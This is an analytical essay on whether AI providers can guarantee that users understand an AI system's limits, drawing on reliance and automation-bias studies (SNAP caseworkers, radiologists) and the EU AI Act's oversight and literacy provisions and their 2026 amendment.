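# Can AI providers guarantee that users understand a system's capacities and limitations?

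## What users are supposed to understand about an AI system

Doctors, clerks, programmers and many others now decide for themselves what to do with answers, scores and recommendations from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. How well they do this depends partly on whether they know a system's capacities and limitations, meaning what it does reliably, what it does badly, and which conditions make the difference. Legislators, standards bodies and companies have begun to demand this knowledge. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, for example, calls for human supervisors who can "properly understand" a high-risk system. Whether a provider can guarantee such understanding depends first on what counts as understanding.

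A caseworker at a Los Angeles nonprofit who helps low-income households with the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, the US food-aid programme once known as food stamps) might use a chatbot built on a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind ChatGPT and Claude. A client in her seventies who lives on Social Security asks whether she can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment, and the chatbot correctly tells the caseworker that she can. The same answer would be wrong for a 40-year-old client with no legally recognised disability, but it would look just as convincing.

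In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) put questions of this kind to 125 caseworkers. Thirty-one worked unaided, and the other 94 saw a chatbot suggestion with each of 45 multiple-choice questions. The researchers scripted the suggestions so that the chatbot's accuracy ranged from 53% to 100%. On the 35 questions where some participants saw a wrong suggestion, unaided caseworkers chose the right answer 38% of the time. That rose to 73% with a right suggestion and fell by about 18 percentage points with a wrong one. The caseworkers had four years in the job on average, yet their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy were almost uncorrelated with its real accuracy (the correlation was 0.04).

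To use the suggestion well, the caseworker would have to know how often the chatbot gets SNAP rules right and which kinds of questions it gets wrong. She would have to notice that the correct answer here depends on the client's age and disability status, and consider whether the chatbot's answer accounts for them. If she had doubts, she would also need a few minutes to check the policy manual.

### Knowing, predicting and acting

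The word "understanding" covers three levels. *Knowing* means having the stated facts about the system, including its purpose, error rate and known weaknesses. *Predicting* means judging whether a given output is right. *Acting* means accepting, checking or overruling the output, as that judgement requires.

A user can know how accurate a system is without being able to predict which of its answers will be wrong. The real chatbot that inspired the SNAP study answered 85% of the study's questions correctly. That figure is useful to a caseworker, but she still cannot tell from it which three or so of the next twenty answers will be wrong.

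Users may also fail to act on what they predict about a system. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) distinguishes between doubting an answer, verifying it and relying on it, and points out that users may see that an answer needs checking and rely on it anyway. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) explains such gaps with a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude in this model and reliance is a behaviour, and workload, self-confidence and time pressure affect whether one leads to the other. A radiologist may suspect that the software has flagged a harmless shadow but let the flag stand because thirty more scans are waiting.

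Users can even act well without the other two levels. In the SNAP experiment, the best predictor of a caseworker's score was how accurate they believed the chatbot to be, although these beliefs were unrelated to its actual accuracy. Gosciak and colleagues' explanation is that unaided caseworkers scored 49% overall, about the same as the worst chatbot in the experiment, so those who followed suggestions more often tended to do better regardless of the suggestions' quality. An employer who looked only at the scores would wrongly conclude that these caseworkers understood the chatbot.

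Blanchard and colleagues found that nearly every study in their review measures reliance, while few measure scepticism directly. Claims about how well users can predict errors are therefore often inferences from what users did.

### Who controls what

Article 3 of the AI Act defines the provider as the company or body that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. It defines the deployer as the organisation that uses the system in its work. The user here is the person who works with the output. If an organisation formally assigns someone to supervise the system, that person is the overseer.

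In the Los Angeles case, the provider is Nava PBC, which built the chatbot. Nava designed it to draw on pre-vetted sources and show direct citations. The deployer, not Nava, determines whether a caseworker with a full waiting room has time to open the citations, because it sets the workload. It also sets the training hours and the rules about when staff may use the tool. The caseworker controls how much attention she pays and what she tells the client.

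*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes hospital software that checks head scans for bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability. The users are the radiologists and emergency clinicians who read the scans. A senior radiologist audits their decisions, and a clinical safety officer monitors whether the software's performance drifts over the months. One person can hold two of these roles. A radiologist who corrects a false flag and then reports the pattern is both using the system and overseeing it. Gaube and colleagues add that overseers need to understand enough to recognise when to step in, and also need the power to do so. A provider can do a good deal to help overseers understand the system, and can build in a way to override its output, but only the hospital can give its staff the authority and time to intervene.

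Users also tend to get the provider's written information second-hand. The AI Act defines instructions for use as information from the provider to the *deployer*, in particular about a system's purpose and proper use, so a manual can be complete and still never reach the staff on a hospital ward. AI literacy, the skills and knowledge people need to use AI systems in an informed way, is an attribute of the people involved and is broader than any one manual. Some users have no deployer, because the Act's definition of the term excludes personal, non-professional use. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash at home has only the provider's product and her own judgment to rely on.

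### Four outcomes

Whatever the setting, the system is right or wrong and the user follows or rejects it.

| | User follows the output | User rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| System is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| System is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Over-reliance is following the system when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Appropriate reliance is following it when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. These are all behaviours, so a programmer who accepts code with a security hole has over-relied, whatever she feels about the tool, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. Automation bias, by contrast, is a disposition to accept a machine's output in place of one's own search and judgement, which can produce over-reliance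 in a particular case.

The table is a simplification, since an LLM's answer can be half right or concern a matter of taste, and a user may keep two paragraphs and delete the third. But it lets us calculate how often a user responds appropriately. Caseworkers in the SNAP study said they followed about 70% of the suggestions, and the quality of the chatbot made no significant difference to how often they agreed with it. Suppose someone follows 70% of a system's outputs regardless of whether they are right, and the system is right 85% of the time. She responds appropriately in 0.85 × 0.70 + 0.15 × 0.30 of cases, or 64%. Someone who follows every output responds appropriately in 85% of cases. With a fairly good system, rejecting outputs indiscriminately is therefore worse than accepting them all, and a user can only beat 85% by telling the good outputs from the bad ones.

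Changing how much people trust the system does not give them that ability. In an experiment on searching for information with a chatbot (*The Decision to Verify*, 2026), participants who trusted chatbots more were more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong. In the table, more trust moves people from the right-hand column to the left in both rows.

Psychologists separate the ability to discriminate from the general inclination to accept or reject by means of signal detection theory. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies it to the checking of AI-assisted work:

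$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(FA), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(FA)\right]$$

Here *H* is the share of errors that the user catches, *FA* is the share of correct material that the user wrongly changes or rejects, and Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A *d′* of zero means that the user cannot tell errors from correct material. Someone who catches 90% of errors and wrongly changes or rejects 10% of correct material has a *d′* of about 2.6. A negative *c* means that the user leans towards rejecting material.

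Real figures are much less impressive. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed over 41,000 judgements from ten datasets, on tasks that ranged from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. When the advice contradicted their own judgement, people rejected wrong advice in 80% of cases, but they also rejected correct advice in 66%. These rates give a *d′* of roughly 0.4 and a *c* of roughly −0.6. The calculation is rough because it pools very different tasks, but it fits what Berger and colleagues conclude from their own model, which is that people discriminate poorly between good and bad advice and, on the whole, use too little of it.

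The set-up probably explains part of why wrong suggestions hurt the caseworkers' performance so much more. The caseworkers saw the suggestion together with the question. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) had 400 participants answer on their own before any advice appeared. They argue that people who skip this step have less reason to engage with the problem, which can artificially increase over-reliance. Which error dominates therefore depends partly on the workflow.

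Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy, in a person or in a model. A user who feels 85% sure of every answer from an 85%-accurate chatbot is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which answers are wrong. Lee and See therefore ask for two more properties. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and specificity is whether that trust attaches to a particular function and moment or only to the system as a whole. Many users lack even calibration. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, participants' confidence generally rose more after they made the wrong decision about whether to rely on the advice than after they made the right one.

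### What the errors cost

Over-reliance understandably gets most of the attention. US states are using AI to help administer benefits, and Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports concern that an AI error about eligibility could cause people to lose essential support. Ibrahim and colleagues recall the lawyers who filed a court brief with six LLM-generated citations to nonexistent cases.

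Under-reliance rarely makes the news, because nobody files a complaint when a professional ignores an AI system's help. In the SNAP study, caseworkers whose chatbot was always right scored only 65% on the hard questions, compared with 22% for their unaided colleagues and the 100% they would have got by copying the chatbot. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". The Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* summarises a 14-week pilot of the Los Angeles chatbot, in which use of the tool tended to decline. This may also be under-reliance, or the caseworkers may have learnt the answers.

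Efforts to reduce over-reliance can make users rely on a system too little. Bo and colleagues tested three measures against over-reliance and found that they generally worked by reducing all reliance, including the useful kind. A provider who only frightens users therefore teaches them very little about when to rely on the system. How to weigh the two errors depends on the task. In the head-scan example, a missed bleed can kill, while a false alarm leads to an unnecessary intervention.

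### An older problem than LLMs

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, had seen both errors in cockpits and control rooms decades before today's chatbots. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance on automation *misuse* and neglect of it *disuse*, which false alarms commonly cause. They added a third term, *abuse*, for when designers and managers automate a task without regard for the effect on human performance and leave the operator with whatever is left over. They argued that abuse promotes both misuse and disuse. On this view, designers and managers bear some of the blame for a user's bad decision.

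Lee and See's 2004 review describes people relying on automation both too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to notice that an automated navigation system had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. Lee and See sought to explain both problems with the idea of appropriate trust. They wrote that trust guides reliance when complexity makes a complete understanding of the automation impractical, which bears directly on whether providers can guarantee understanding. They were writing about autopilots and process controllers, which do one job.

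Their review also reports that people can work with faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand, and that a small fault with unpredictable effects damages trust more than a large but constant one. Users seem to cope with limits they can predict. The limits of LLMs can be hard to see because these systems will attempt almost anything, which can create what Ibrahim and colleagues call an illusion of universal competence.

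A provider can convey those weak spots in several ways. Documents can state the facts, which helps with knowing. The interface can display sources or signs of doubt beside a particular answer, which might help with predicting. An LLM also produces statements about its own reliability, which can improve users' understanding or undermine it. Training can give users practice at all three levels. Lee and See recommended early versions of most of these methods. Their first rule was to design for appropriate trust rather than greater trust. They also advised showing the automation's past performance and how it varies with the situation, explaining its purpose and range, training operators in its expected reliability, and being careful with human-like features such as a synthetic voice.

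The remaining option is to change the system so that users have less to understand, by limiting what it will do or making it simpler to operate. Lee and See thought a simpler, less capable machine might sometimes be the better choice, if people could judge correctly when to rely on it.

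## What the law requires of providers, and whether it requires a guarantee

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes close to requiring providers to make people understand their systems, but it covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, and AI for certain sensitive purposes, such as hiring, education, credit scoring and border control. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a Commission estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. Hospital software that checks head scans for bleeding would normally be high-risk, but a general-purpose chatbot that someone asks about a rash would not normally be.

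Article 6(3) exempts a system with a sensitive purpose from the Act's high-risk requirements if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it only supports a human's assessment. The provider makes that judgement itself before the system goes on sale. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may over-rely on a system that is only meant to support them. The exemption can then remove the Act's safeguard against automation bias where that bias is a real danger.

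### From "fully" to "properly"

The Commission's first proposal for the Act, in April 2021, set a stricter requirement than the current law. It required oversight measures to enable overseers to "fully understand the capacities and limitations" of a high-risk system. Article 14 now requires a provider to supply the system in such a way that overseers "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate", to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations".

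Many providers could never have met the standard of "fully", because nobody, including the developers, fully understands what a large language model can and cannot do. "Properly" presumably means as much understanding as overseeing the system requires. That standard is more sensible but vaguer, since a radiologist and a clinical safety officer may need to understand different things about the same software.

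"Relevant" excludes limits that have no bearing on how deployers will use the system. The provider has a lot of influence over which limits are relevant, because it defines the system's intended purpose in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. But it cannot exclude every inconvenient limit this way, because Article 14 also covers risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse". If hospitals predictably run children's scans through software meant for adults, the software's weakness on children's scans is arguably relevant too.

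The 2021 draft already included the qualification "as appropriate to the circumstances". Legislators then added proportionality, which lets providers weigh the cost of a measure against the risk. A provider could more easily justify leaving out practice sessions for a tool that sorts applications to an evening course than for one that detects bleeding in the brain.

The word "enable" appears in both versions, so even the 2021 draft did not require that any overseer understand the system. A provider enables an overseer by giving her what a suitable person would need to understand it, even if she never reads the manual. The adopted text also ties the duty to how the provider supplies the system to the deployer, so the handover is the natural point to judge the provider's work.

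Under the same paragraph of Article 14, overseers must also be able to interpret the system's output correctly, disregard or override it in any particular situation, and bring the system to a safe halt. These abilities go beyond knowing facts about the system and correspond roughly to predicting and acting. But the article sets no minimum score for any of them, such as a share of errors that overseers must catch.

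For remote biometric identification systems, such as those that match faces in a crowd against a watch list, legislators set a firmer requirement by prescribing a procedure. When the system reports a match, the deployer may not act on it until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule for police, migration, border and asylum authorities where it considers the rule disproportionate. An inspector can check fairly easily whether two people signed off on a match, but it is much harder to establish whether either of them properly understood the system.

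### What goes to the deployer, and what the deployer must add

Article 13 governs the instructions for use. They must be "concise, complete, correct and clear", which is already a difficult combination for a complex system, and deployers must be able to understand them. They have to state:

- the intended purpose;
- the accuracy that the provider measured in testing and that deployers can expect;
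- any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy;
- foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse;
- where appropriate, performance for particular groups of people and the kind of input data the system needs;
- the human oversight measures, including technical aids for interpreting the output.

For the head-scan software, this would mean stating the share of bleeds it detects and warning of any drop in performance with, say, older scanners. That information mostly helps with *knowing*. Article 13 is also about informing deployers, so a provider can comply even if the instructions never reach a radiologist. How much users learn from instructions that do reach them is a separate, empirical question.

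Article 14(4)(b) adds that overseers must be able "to remain aware" of automation bias. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, this is the first EU rule to name a cognitive bias. The reference was already in the 2021 draft. A European Parliament opinion had referred to experiments in which people came to give AI more autonomy than its designers intended, but the recitals of the final Act do not explain why legislators singled out this bias. The article also does not mention the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, in which people trust an algorithm less than a human even when the algorithm is more accurate. A provider who took the text literally could therefore address over-reliance but ignore under-reliance.

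The deployer's main duty, in Article 26(2), is to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training, and authority" and to give them the necessary support. This demands more than the provider's duty to enable understanding, because the people the deployer chooses must actually have the competence. A deployer, such as a hospital or public office, therefore comes closer than the provider to owing an outcome under the Act.

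None of these three articles applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for the sensitive purposes in Annex III of the Act, and in August 2027 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I. In November 2025 the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a proposal to simplify the Act, said that late technical standards and slow national authorities had put those dates at risk. It suggested starting the countdown to application only once standards or other guidance were ready, with two final deadlines in case they were not. Parliament preferred fixed dates. The articles are now due to take effect on 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I.

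Even then, the duties will not apply to every system in use. According to the European Commission's proposal, more units of a model already on the market before the relevant date can be sold without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. The head-scan software might also avoid these duties under a new Article 2(13), which lets the Commission limit how several articles, including 13 and 14, apply to products whose own safety laws offer equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which products and requirements this covers, so makers of medical AI cannot yet be certain which parts of Article 14 they will have to meet.

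### How the literacy duty lost its threshold

The AI literacy duty in Article 4 has applied to AI systems of every risk level since February 2025. The think tank interface describes it as the first such duty to cover a whole economy, and reports that other regions have training rules only for particular sectors.

In its original form, Article 4 obliged providers and deployers to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. The words "to their best extent" made this a duty to make an effort, not to guarantee the outcome, as "ensure" alone would suggest. *European Commission clarifies literacy requirements under the AI Act*, by the law firm CMS, notes that the duty involved no mandatory exams or certificates.

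The Commission's 2025 proposal would have removed the duty from companies altogether. The Commission argued that a single rule did not suit all organisations and that the burden fell hardest on small ones. It also stressed that the training obligations for deployers of high-risk systems would remain. The Council took its position on 13 March 2026 and Parliament on 26 March (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). They disagreed about who should have the duty.

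| Version | Who must act | What they must do about staff literacy |
|---|---|---|
| Original Act, 2024 | Providers and deployers | Take measures to ensure a sufficient level, to their best extent |
| Commission, November 2025 | Commission and member states | Encourage providers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level |
| Council, March 2026 | Commission and member states | Encourage them, guided by common objectives from the European AI Board |
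| Parliament, March 2026 | Providers and deployers | Take steps to help improve literacy, with public support |
| Amended Act, July 2026 | Providers and deployers | Take measures to support the development of literacy |

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a table comparing the institutions' versions, includes the Council's draft recital. According to the recital, companies would still need competent people under Article 26(2), and perhaps also to fulfil their risk-management duties under Article 9. Parliament adopted its position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. On 7 May, negotiators reached a deal that kept the duty on companies, as Parliament wanted, but in a weaker form than in the original Act.

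The result is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that much of the old wording survives. Organisations must still consider their staff's knowledge, experience and training, the context of use, and the people on whom they will use the system. But the regulation removes the phrase "sufficient level" and adds a sentence stating that nobody has to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

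The new sentence probably matters less than the loss of the threshold. The old Article 4 did not require a guarantee for each individual either, although the recital to the new regulation refers to "stringent obligations" that did not suit everyone. But the old text did require a sufficient level of literacy, so if a bank gave its staff a one-hour webinar, an authority could ask whether they had reached that level afterwards. Under the new text, the bank can answer that the webinar supported the development of their literacy. An authority might still object that a measure known to teach nobody anything does not "support" literacy, and the reference to "any individual" leaves some room for judging an organisation's staff as a whole, but this case is harder to make than it was before July.

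Article 4 would do little for most users even if its standard were stricter. It covers an organisation's own staff and others who operate or use AI systems on its behalf, such as contractors. A software company has to support the literacy of its own engineers and support agents, but if a hospital's radiologists use its product, the hospital is responsible for their literacy. The duty does not cover customers, patients or the general public, although the Act's definition of AI literacy mentions people affected by AI. Under Article 50, someone who uses a chatbot at home has a right to know that she is dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, but she can know this without knowing what the system gets wrong.

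### Results, means and two kinds of guarantee

Lawyers in France and other civil-law countries distinguish between a duty of result and a duty of means. A courier has a duty of result, so if the parcel does not arrive, the courier is in breach even if they drove carefully. A doctor normally has a duty of means, which is to treat the patient with proper care. A patient who does not recover must show what the doctor did wrong to establish a breach.

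The AI Act gives providers both duties of result and duties of means. Providers owe results for what they supply, so the instructions must be correct and the function that halts the system must work. Good intentions do not excuse a false accuracy figure. But the Act says overseers must be "enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to understand the system, which reads much more like a duty of means.

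It is debatable how demanding this duty of means is. Laux and Ruschemeier expect many providers to interpret Article 14 to mean that a paragraph in the manual is enough to enable awareness of automation bias. They reject this interpretation because the article requires that people can oversee the system *effectively*, which they argue is meaningless if nobody assesses whether the measures worked. They even suggest that if automation bias occurs, it could be evidence that a provider or deployer failed in its duty.

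Their argument is convincing against a provider who prints a warning and never tests it, but less convincing as a case for a duty of result. The opening paragraph of Article 14 requires a system that people *can* effectively oversee, not that they succeed every time. The most plausible reading is that the provider's measures have to work for suitable overseers in realistic conditions. If one tired radiologist accepts a wrong flag, that would not show that the provider is in breach, but if 60 of 100 trained radiologists misread the same probability score, that would be strong evidence against the provider. This is an interpretation, and courts cannot rule on a breach of Article 14 until the article applies.

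"Guarantee" is also ambiguous. It can mean *assuring an outcome* or *answering for it if it fails*. A company that guarantees a washing machine for five years does not know that the machine will last that long, but promises to repair or replace it if it breaks. To assure an outcome, a company needs control over it, whereas answering for a failure requires only the money and the willingness to pay.

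A provider cannot guarantee that people it never meets, and whose working day it does not control, will understand a system, and nothing in Articles 4, 13 or 14 requires it to. It could offer the other kind of guarantee by contract, for example by promising to retrain a hospital's staff for free, or refund part of the price, if fewer than an agreed share of them pass a test on the system's limits. The Act does not require this either. An authority can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching its high-risk duties, but only for the provider's own failings. If the provider did everything that was appropriate and proportionate and the overseer still misunderstood the system, the provider has not breached Article 14. Compensation for people who are harmed falls mainly under other law, such as product liability.

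### The wrong addressee and the missing proof

Laux and Ruschemeier mainly criticise the Act for placing the duty concerning automation bias on providers but not explicitly on deployers. The psychological research they review attributes the bias to many causes. Some concern the product, such as the interface and the way it presents information. Others concern the person, such as tiredness, conscientiousness and training, or the workplace, such as workload, the complexity of the task and whether people have to account for their decisions. The provider controls the product and the instructions, but the deployer controls most of what happens at work, and Article 26 does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier consider it plausible that courts could read such a duty into the "necessary competence" of Article 26(2).

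The arrangement could also lead providers who fear a fine for over-reliance to make overseers doubt the system, for example with frequent notices that an output may be unreliable. If the overseers then reject good outputs, this harms the deployer and the people about whom the system makes recommendations. The law would reward the provider for getting overseers to accept fewer bad outputs, even if they also rejected more good ones. Bo and colleagues found the same trade-off in their experiment.

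Breaches are also hard to prove. Awareness is a state of mind, and a single bad decision can't be reliably attributed to automation bias, since the overseer might have made the same mistake without the system. Researchers demonstrate the bias through experiments with many decisions, but re-enacting a hospital's or a bank's oversight in this way after something has gone wrong would usually be too expensive and slow. Laux and Ruschemeier consider standardised tests of a person's susceptibility, but they note that psychologists still dispute the predictive value of the Implicit Association Test, the best-known test for a different unconscious bias. They conclude that courts will have to rely on experts who review the conditions of oversight. Such an expert might look at what the overseers had been told about the bias, or check the time stamps for decisions that took only a few seconds.

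In some tasks it is unclear which decisions were wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from research by Langer and colleagues about software that selects candidates for job interviews. The provider states that each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the most successful group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and the software picks four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is below the threshold, but the difference is only one person. An overseer might reasonably consider the selection fair. EU non-discrimination law does not bind her to the provider's threshold, and courts have tended to judge discrimination by context more than by statistics. If she accepts the list, it is hard to tell whether she over-relied on the software or exercised her judgement.

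### What regulators can answer

Regulators have a fairly good reply to the objection that the duty falls on the wrong party, because the Act connects the provider's duties with the deployer's. Article 14(3) recognises oversight measures that the provider builds into the system and measures that it identifies for the deployer to carry out. The instructions for use must describe both, and Article 26(1) obliges the deployer to follow those instructions. The maker of the head-scan software could, for instance, specify a maximum number of scans per hour or a second reader for certain cases. It would then influence the ward's workload without having to control it. Article 26(2) covers the rest by requiring deployers to assign oversight to competent people. The Council relied on this provision when it argued that a softer Article 4 would leave the need for competent staff intact.

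A weakness of this reply is that providers have a commercial incentive to ask little of deployers, because demanding a second reader makes a product more expensive to use than a competitor's. A provider may also know too little about a particular hospital to ask for the right things.

Regulators can reply that they do not have to prove what any overseer was thinking. Before a high-risk system goes on sale, the provider has to draw up technical documentation showing that it meets the Act's requirements, including those of Article 14. An authority can ask how the provider knows that overseers are able to understand the system. A provider who has tested the instructions and the interface on radiologists can show the results. A provider who has tested neither will struggle to answer, even if no accident has happened. The dispute is then about the quality of the provider's evidence, which is much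 easier to examine than one person's state of mind. This does little for a patient who has to show afterwards that poor understanding led to a particular missed bleed.

Authorities would still need to decide how good the evidence has to be. The Act leaves much of this detail to harmonised standards, technical documents from the European standards bodies. A provider that follows them is presumed to comply with the requirements they cover. Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards on oversight to refer to current research on how people work with AI and on all the relevant biases, so that the requirement keeps pace with the evidence. They see empirical testing of each oversight arrangement as a possible "gold standard", but doubt that legislators or standards bodies will want to prescribe anything so expensive for every high-risk system. A checklist of known causes and remedies, verified by psychologists,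 would be a cheaper alternative. They looked to standards because they thought an amendment of the Act unlikely any time soon. Legislators amended it a year later, but did not change the wording on automation bias.

The European Union regulation that postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026 still gave "the delayed preparation of standards" as a reason. The Commission's 2025 proposal had also listed guidelines in preparation on the high-risk requirements and on the obligations of providers and deployers. Until such standards and guidelines settle what "properly understand" means in practice, a provider preparing for December 2027 has to decide for itself which limits an overseer must know, which errors the overseer should be able to catch, and how many of the people it tests must succeed. It then needs to record its reasons and the test results in the technical documentation.

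## Why people who know a system's limits still over-rely on it

Even if a provider documents every relevant limit and every overseer passes a test on them, some overseers will still accept wrong outputs that they had the skill to catch. A clerk can know that a system gets one case in 200 wrong and still approve that case, because nothing about it reminded her of what she knew. Psychologists have several explanations for such lapses, some with much better evidence than others.

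### Attention moves elsewhere

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on two problems that researchers had mostly studied separately. Complacency means monitoring an automated system too little. Automation bias leads people to miss problems because the system raised no alarm (omission errors) and to follow wrong recommendations despite available evidence against them (commission errors).

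Parasuraman and Manzey traced both problems largely to attention. Complacency appears when people are doing several things at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. If the system is nearly always right, people tend to focus on the manual tasks instead. A radiologist who glances at the software's "no bleed" and moves on to the next scan is directing her limited attention to where she expects to find something.

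Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that complacency affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it. Automation bias also affects both groups, occurs in teams as well as individuals, and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". This is a problem for Article 14 of the AI Act, which is meant to keep overseers aware of automation bias, because an overseer can be aware of the bias and still have it. The finding does not rule out training that reduces the bias without preventing it. The review also attributed both problems to an interaction between the person, the situation and the automation, and providers and deployers can change the last two.

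Eye-tracking shows the mechanism more directly. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on a radiology news site, describes an experiment in which the AI failed to flag some cancers. In these cases, the median share of cancers that readers detected fell from 71% to 39%, and readers looked less often and more briefly. Many of them probably had not looked long enough to form an opinion of their own to weigh against the AI's.

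In an earlier experiment, published in 2023 as *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists with different amounts of experience grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a finding is. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system, but the researchers had simulated the system and made 12 of the suggestions wrong. Inexperienced readers chose the correct grade for about 80% of the mammograms with a right suggestion and about 20% of those with a wrong one. Experience helped a lot, but even very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when the suggestion was wrong.

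An error rate of 24% is very high, so these figures show how radiologists respond to a wrong label but are weak evidence of how often wrong labels would mislead them in a clinic. The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging also notes that the researchers did not compare these results with the radiologists' performance without AI. The drop of 37 percentage points among the very experienced readers therefore combines the harm from wrong suggestions with any help they got from right ones.

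### One error in 200

Even someone with attention to spare may have good reasons to stop checking. A reviewer in a benefits office, for example, might receive 40 AI-drafted decisions on claims a day, or 200 a week, and know that one in 200 is wrong. Checking a draft properly against the file takes her three minutes, so checking them all takes ten hours a week. The drafts contain one error a week on average, but in 37% of weeks (0.995²⁰⁰) they contain none.

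A check is worth the time if

$$p \times c \times L > t$$

where *p* is the probability that the draft is wrong, *c* is the probability that the check catches the error, *L* is the cost of an uncaught error and *t* is the cost of the check, both measured in working time. If she catches 90% of errors, *L* has to exceed 3 ÷ (0.005 × 0.9) minutes, or about 11 hours. A wrongly refused benefit may well cost the claimant more than that. It costs the reviewer perhaps half an hour of correspondence, and only if the claimant complains.

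Suppose she cuts back to checking one draft in ten. She now checks 20 drafts a week and finds a wrong one about every ten weeks. The other errors leave the office without her noticing. The system seems to her to have become more reliable, though only how often she checks has changed, and this makes it easier to check even less.

Checking everything could also make the decisions worse. Suppose the reviewer catches 90% of the errors but wrongly changes 2% of the correct drafts. Her *d′* would be about 3.3, while the figures from Berger and colleagues imply roughly 0.4 for people who receive AI advice. Yet in an average week she would fix 0.9 errors and spoil four correct drafts. Her checking would do good overall only if missing an error were more than four times as harmful as spoiling a correct draft.

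Real reviewers do not do this arithmetic, but the example shows that a reviewer can stop checking without being ignorant or lazy. Telling this reviewer the error rate again, or more precisely, would only confirm her reasons for skipping checks. Knowing which drafts are more likely to be wrong, or having a quicker way to check them, would help her more. A 20-second check that worked equally well would be worthwhile if a missed error would waste more than about 74 minutes.

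### Answers that sound finished

LLMs add a difficulty because, unlike most warning lights and risk scores, they answer in fluent prose, often with reasons. Fluency on a subject is some evidence of competence in people, but an LLM can be just as fluent when it is wrong.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, examined whether having an AI's answer available affects people's decision to answer at all. Because following AI advice is often sensible, they chose questions that the chatbot, Step 3.5 Flash, got wrong almost every time. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 participants six questions about minor visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and always let them decline to answer.

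In the first experiment, participants declined to answer 36% of the questions without the chatbot and 6% when they could consult it. In a replication with pre-recorded wrong answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. When the answer appeared on screen unrequested, they were 35% and 1%. Across the experiments that measured accuracy, participants who weren't paid for accuracy answered an average of 27.5% of questions correctly without the chatbot and 9.2% with it. The chatbot must therefore have displaced some right answers, as well as supplying answers to questions people would otherwise have declined. In the one experiment that measured confidence, participants who weren't paid for accuracy averaged 29.6 out of 100 without the chatbot and 75.9 with it.

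Participants never learnt which model they were using, so the results show what people do by default, and well-informed users may behave differently. The choice of model matters too. Marcoccia and colleagues also tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which all failed on the hardest question but often got the others right. Nobody has yet tested whether people stop answering "I don't know" to the same extent when the chatbot is usually right. Fluency is also only one possible explanation, because none of the five experiments varied how fluent the answers were. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that participants may just have trusted the AI, or that having an answer available may have made people see less downside in committing to one.

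In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Wharton researchers Shaw and Nave (2026) named a related pattern "cognitive surrender", in which someone adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of their own intuition and deliberation. They distinguish this from offloading a task, as with a calculator, where the person keeps control of the reasoning.

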